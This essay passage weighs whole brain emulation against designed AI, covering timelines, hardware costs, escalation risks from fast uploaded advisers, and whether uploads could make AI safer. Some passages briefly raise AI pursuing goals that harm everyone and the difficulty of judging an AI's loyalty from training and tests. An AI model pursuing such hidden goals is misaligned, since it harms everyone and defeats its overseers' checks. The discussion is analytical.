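Fear of another country's lead could be dangerous. Shulman (2011) noted that advanced AI might bring overwhelming military advantage, which gives governments a reason to pursue even very risky research. The same would apply to uploads if they could quickly design weapons or break into foreign networks. Defensive measures could increase the fear, because a country that copied its best security expert a thousand times would look much like one preparing a cyberattack.

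Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that uploads would probably be safer if they arrived sooner, because slower computers would make their effects more gradual. If chip prices halved every two years, the money that buys chips for 2,000 uploads in 2026 would buy chips for about 2 million in 2046. A country that made the first upload in 2046 could therefore have a large workforce almost at once. But an early arrival would leave governments less time to agree on rules.

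They also suggest, less confidently, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer, because there would then be more uploads at the start. If these came from many different people, it would be harder for one person's copies to dominate.

The Indian think tank ORF (2026) warns that uploads in government or the military could decide faster than humans, which would leave less time for decisions and raise the risk of escalation. It also expects responsibility to be harder to assign when identical minds run in several places. If a copy of a general attacked a foreign network, the victim might not know whether the general's government had sent it or someone had stolen it.

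While a president slept for eight hours, an uploaded adviser running at five times human speed would have 40 hours to think. At 1,000 times, it would have 11 months. Two such advisers on opposite sides could go through a whole crisis, with threats, offers and misunderstandings, before either president woke up.

Faster thinking could also prevent a war. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so leaders have only minutes to decide whether a warning is real. To an upload running at five times human speed, half an hour would feel like two and a half hours, which might be enough to find a faulty sensor. Governments could use fast uploads to check warnings and leave the decision to fire to humans. They would be tempted to let uploads decide too if they thought the other side already had, and a joint inspection team would have to find out whether humans or uploads were really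 giving the orders.

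## What changes if artificial intelligence arrives first

A president will probably have capable AI advisers long before anyone can upload a human adviser. Hanson's 1994 scenario assumed that uploads would arrive before people had built any other machine as capable as themselves. *The Age of Em* relies on the same assumption. *AGI Timelines* (2016), a blog post about the book, says that one of the book's most important assumptions is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), designed AI with broadly human abilities, will take a long time to develop.

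### The likely order

In 2026, designed AI solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades and sped up research at Anthropic, though the best models still fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own staff. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Tabarrok (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. Aaronson calls the change "wildly unevenly distributed", because he still unloads his own dishwasher.

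In the November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, every forecaster thinks AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (80,000 Hours, 2026) reports that people still disagree about timelines because no clear evidence has settled the question.

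The estimates for emulation are much later. The table combines two sets of figures from Schons.

| Emulation | Optimistic date | Cautious date | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insect or larval fish | within 3 to 8 years | not given | $100 million |
| Mouse | mid-2030s | mid-2040s to mid-2050s | $1 billion |
| Human | late 2040s | late 2060s to late 2090s | tens of billions |

The human model in the last row isn't an upload of a particular person. Schons expects the first such model to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. Schons considers a model of one person's memories and personality a further, more speculative step, so an upload of a trained lawyer would come later still. Even if designed AI arrived fifteen years later than forecast, it would still come first.

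Much of the delay comes from the size of the human brain. The human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fruit fly's and 30 million times the volume, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025). In his guide to the subject, Schons estimates that getting from a mouse brain to a human one would take about 20 years if costs fell as they have for computer chips, and perhaps less than ten if they fell as fast as they did for DNA sequencing.

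### Hanson's case for uploads

Hanson hasn't abandoned the scenario, and in 2026 he gave a talk on *The Age of Em* at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico. His published forecasts for AI are older. Bergal (2019) interviewed him and reported that he thought human-level AI was at least a century away. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, a short piece written when GPT-3 was news, he gave a median date of 2150 and was "pretty sure" it wouldn't happen within thirty years. He thought emulations were slightly more likely than language models to reach that point first.

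He has learned to distrust impressive AI demonstrations. Some persuaded him to leave graduate school for AI research in 1983, and he says similar ones have appeared every decade since 1950. He prefers to look at who gets paid. By that measure, people were well ahead of machines in general, computers were a distant third and AI was last. He would start to worry about displacement once AI's share of the pay was high.

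Income is a poor measure of how much work AI does, because AI is so cheap. If a report costs $600 from a person and nine cents from a model, AI could write half of all reports and account for less than a thousandth of the money spent on them.

Hanson has another argument, which doesn't require uploads to come first. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he points out that old technologies often survive alongside better ones, as walking has survived the car. Mental work is so varied that human minds might stay competitive at many tasks. Computers now improve while human brains don't, but uploads would run on the same hardware as AI, so Hanson expects them to win back many jobs that people had lost to software. He thinks his book would still be relevant if uploads earned only 10 percent of world income. He had put the chance that it will be a useful guide at 5 percent or more, and he raised that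 estimate to 80 percent.

This argument assumes that no single team will suddenly invent AGI. Hanson considers it "pretty crazy" to think one will, and he may be right, since several companies have built today's AI over many years. But the result is one kind of system that can do law, programming and mathematics, so the variety of mental work protects human minds less than he expected. The argument is also weak on hardware, because running on the same chips as AI helps an upload only if the upload doesn't need thousands of times as many.

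### Why uploads would come at least a year later

Advanced AI could make uploads possible much sooner. Experts spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron correcting software's tracing of one cubic millimeter of human cortex. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, or 150 million people working for a year. AI could probably do nearly all of this work.

AI couldn't do the same for the laboratory work. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates how long each step would take even if superintelligent AI ran the project.

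| Step | Time | What sets the pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning how neurons change with experience | 3–12 months | each batch of cells takes 1–3 months to mature |
| Scanning mouse brains and testing the models | 2–4 months | each correction takes weeks or months |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | chemical preparation alone takes weeks |

The steps mostly have to be done in order. djbinder estimates a total of about six months if everything works the first time or, more realistically, over a year. The upper ends of the ranges add up to 20 months.

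Researchers would want to upload several mice successfully before scanning a human volunteer, and a cautious team might insist on monkeys too. Scanning destroys the brain, so if they found out afterwards that they had failed to record an important protein, they would have killed the volunteer for nothing.

djbinder doubts that AI could find a very different way to scan. Light scatters in deep tissue, and MRI can't show single synapses. X-rays can image preserved tissue in fine detail without slicing it, but at the speeds shown so far a human brain would take millions of years.

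Even a year may be too short, because the estimate depends on equipment that doesn't exist yet. Scanning a brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes, so scanning it in three months would take 64,000. Manufacturers make a few hundred comparable instruments a year. The figure of 16,000 also depends on combining the fastest optics with a method of preparing tissue that has so far worked only with slower ones. With the slower optics, a three-month scan would take 3.6 million microscopes.

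Someone would also have to be willing to spend around $10 billion on the first upload. Employers who could already rent capable AI would have little reason to pay for it. Uploads could therefore become possible a year or two after AGI and still not appear for decades.

### What an AI model costs by comparison

djbinder's central estimate for one upload is 20,000 H100s, at $40,000 an hour. A copy of a leading AI model runs on 8 to 16 H100s, so the same hardware could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies. Each copy would cost $16 to $32 an hour.

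The difference is larger for a particular piece of work. A 2,000-word memo takes about 3,000 tokens, which cost 3 to 9 cents at prices of $10 to $30 per million. An upload that spent three hours on it at human speed would cost $120,000, more than a million times as much. This exaggerates the difference, because models often generate many more tokens while reasoning before they answer. If a model used 100 times as many tokens, the memo would cost $3 to $9, and the upload would still be 13,000 to 40,000 times as expensive.

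Cheaper chips wouldn't close the cost gap between uploads and AI models, because both run on the same hardware. If hardware prices halved every two years, the cost of running an upload could fall to a senior professional's pay in about 15 years, but the cost of running AI would fall too. Uploads could catch up only through savings that didn't also help AI, such as a more compact way to store synapses. Even at one byte per synapse, an upload would need about 2,100 H100s, at least 130 times as many as a copy of an AI model.

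Distillation could reduce the cost much further. But djbinder expects purpose-built AI to remain ahead, because a network that faithfully copies a person's thinking also copies its inefficiencies. Brains devote much of their processing to things like vision and movement, which developers can leave out of an AI designed for contract law.

### What would still need uploads

Artificial intelligence would have most of the same economic effects as uploading, because those effects require only workers that factories can make. An AI model that could do all of a lawyer's work for $32 an hour would push lawyers' pay toward that figure, and nobody would have to find an upload like Ben who was willing to live on very little. Models of economic growth also don't depend on whether the machine workers are uploads or AI. At $30,000 per chip, the hardware for one copy of an AI model costs $240,000 to $480,000.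 That price would have to halve four or five times to reach Erdil and Besiroglu's limit of $15,000 per worker, or fewer if one copy did the work of several people. The price of hardware for an upload would have to halve more than 15 times.

Designed AI would also take over much of the research and self-improvement. Its developers can train a better model from scratch, which uploading doesn't allow. Governments could staff an army or a secret police with copies of a model they trusted. But they would have to judge its loyalty from its training and tests, without a record as long as a human officer's. Energy use would depend on how much computing people wanted, whatever the computers were doing.

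Designed AI can't supply a particular person's memories, relationships and character. A family firm might want its founder's judgment, and some clients might accept an upload of their old lawyer but not an AI, though these markets are small at $40,000 an hour.

The moral questions would also change. The argument that a faithful emulation is conscious relies on it doing the same processing as a brain, so it is little help in judging whether designed AI is conscious. If AI workers felt nothing, an economy with trillions of them would have no poor majority, and the difficult question would be how to share the output among humans. If they did have feelings, they would raise the same problems of poverty and rights as uploads, but their interests would be harder to recognize because their minds would be less familiar than a human's.

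Demand for uploads might then come mainly from people who wanted to be uploaded. As consumers living on savings or public support, they would have little effect on wages. Someone who could spend $100,000 a year would have to wait for the cost to fall 3,500-fold, which would take about 24 years if it halved every two years.

### Uploads as a route to safe AI

Some people fear that AI far more capable than humans might pursue goals that harm everyone, and they want uploads because they hope uploads would be safer. Salamon made this case in her talk on emulation.

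She started from the idea that an upload would inherit human values. An upload of a kind person would care about people from the start, whereas developers have to train designed AI to care and can't be sure they have succeeded. She admitted that human values also have a bad side, and illustrated this with a picture of marching soldiers.

Uploads could also give careful people more time. Salamon imagined a country with a four-year lead in an AI race, as she said the United States had with the atomic bomb. If its uploaded researchers ran 1,000 times as fast as people, they would have 4,000 years to work on safety. And because uploads would speed up as computers did, the AI programs they were testing wouldn't seem to them to get any faster.

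Some also hope that uploads would lead to superintelligence more slowly, because brains are hard to improve. But Salamon expects uploaded researchers to go on to design AI, so uploads would at best make that later step safer.

The cost estimates badly weaken the argument about time. At five times human speed, an upload would experience four years as 20 years, not 4,000. Running 100 uploads for those four years would cost $140 billion and provide 2,000 years of work. Hiring 500 senior professionals for the same period would provide as much for about $800 million. The uploads' one remaining advantage would be that each could follow a single line of thought for 20 years before the deadline.

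djbinder also doubts that uploads would be trustworthy. Small errors in the rules for learning could leave an upload "effectively drunk or insane", and even a perfect copy of a good person might behave badly in circumstances no human has ever faced. He adds that developers can see more of what happens inside language models and will have tested them much more. That seems only partly right, because researchers could record every neuron in an upload as well, and people have long experience of judging human character. But all that experience comes from judging people who can't be copied, paused or edited.

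In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell dismissed creating a superintelligence through brain emulation as obviously a bad idea. The most worrying step is enhancing the emulated person's intelligence. If a single drug can noticeably change someone's character, a large increase in intelligence could change it much more, and nobody would know in advance which values would survive.

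A more modest proposal is to study an upload as a working example of human values and use the findings to design AI. That would take fewer uploads, but people differ, so one brain might be a poor guide. Researchers can also study human values without killing anyone, by interviewing living people and observing their choices.

### What a pause on AI would have to look like

Uploads could help with AI safety only if they arrived before the important decisions about AI, which would probably require an enforced worldwide pause. A pause that began once AI could do most of the analysis for an upload project might have to last only a year or two. If it began earlier, something like Schons's dates would apply again, and the pause would have to last 20 years or more. To have an even chance of lasting 20 years, a pause could have no more than a 3.4 percent chance of collapsing each year.

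The rules would also have to distinguish uploads from AI. The simplest way to enforce a pause is to limit large data centers, but one upload needs 20,000 H100s, so a strict limit would ban uploads as well.

djbinder calculates how much it would help to spend $100 million on emulation research before AGI. He estimates that this would bring uploads forward by about 0.3 months, or nine days. Those nine days matter only if the pause would otherwise collapse just before uploads were ready. With a constant chance h of collapse each month, T months needed to build uploads and Δ months saved, the probability of that is about

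e^(−hT) × h × Δ

If T is 12 months, the result is highest when h is 1/12, at only 0.9 percent. djbinder uses 0.3 percent because the timing is unlikely to be ideal. He guesses that there is a 10 percent chance that uploads would be useful at all and, if so, a 10 percent chance of a pause. He assumes that having uploads in time would reduce the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction by 10 percentage points. Multiplying these figures gives a reduction in risk of about three in a million.

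Little evidence supports either 10 percent guess. If both were 50 percent, the benefit would be 25 times as large. Someone could reasonably reach a different conclusion from djbinder, but they would have to be much more optimistic that a long pause will happen and that uploads can be trusted.

### Whether to speed up emulation research

The main objection to speeding up emulation research is that it might speed up dangerous AI instead, a problem Salamon also saw. Emulation needs better hardware, brain imaging and models of neurons, and all three would also help people build AI that works like a brain. Participants at a 2011 workshop estimated an 85 percent chance that brain-inspired AI would arrive before emulation.

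The strongest version of this worry is that emulation research does net harm unless it succeeds completely. Researchers halfway to an upload might know how the cortex learns, which AI companies could use, but not how to reproduce anyone's values. Keeping such a large project secret for decades would be very hard. Filling the gaps with machine learning wouldn't solve the problem, because it is easier to train a component that works well than one that works as a human brain does. The result could be a capable mind that acts like a person for half a minute and then gradually stops acting like one.

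How serious this danger is depends on how much AI researchers can still learn from brains, and recent history suggests it isn't much. Neuroscience inspired the first neural networks and later the ones that made computers good at recognizing images, but it had little to do with the methods behind today's language models. djbinder estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. The danger would be greater if current methods stopped improving and the missing idea turned out to be something brains do. It would be smaller for projects that only map connections, since a wiring diagram doesn't show how the brain learns.

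Avoiding a hardware overhang is also a weaker reason to hurry uploading now that AI companies are buying so many chips. An overhang is a stock of computers big enough to run many copies of a new kind of mind as soon as someone makes the first. Eckersley and Sandberg favored early uploads partly to avoid one. *AI 2027* forecasts that the world's stock will grow from 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 100 million a year later, enough to run 5,000 uploads. Faster emulation research could hardly get ahead of that growth. The overhang would also be less dangerous if AI came first, because the chips would already be in use, and anyone running an upload would have to outbid the users of more than a thousand copies of an AI model.

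Schons began studying emulation mainly because he hoped it would make AI act more in line with human values. He says he is less certain now, because AI has developed so quickly. He still expects brain models to help researchers understand mental illness and decide which parts of the brain to treat. He thinks models of honeybees or mosquitoes could be the first to pay for themselves.
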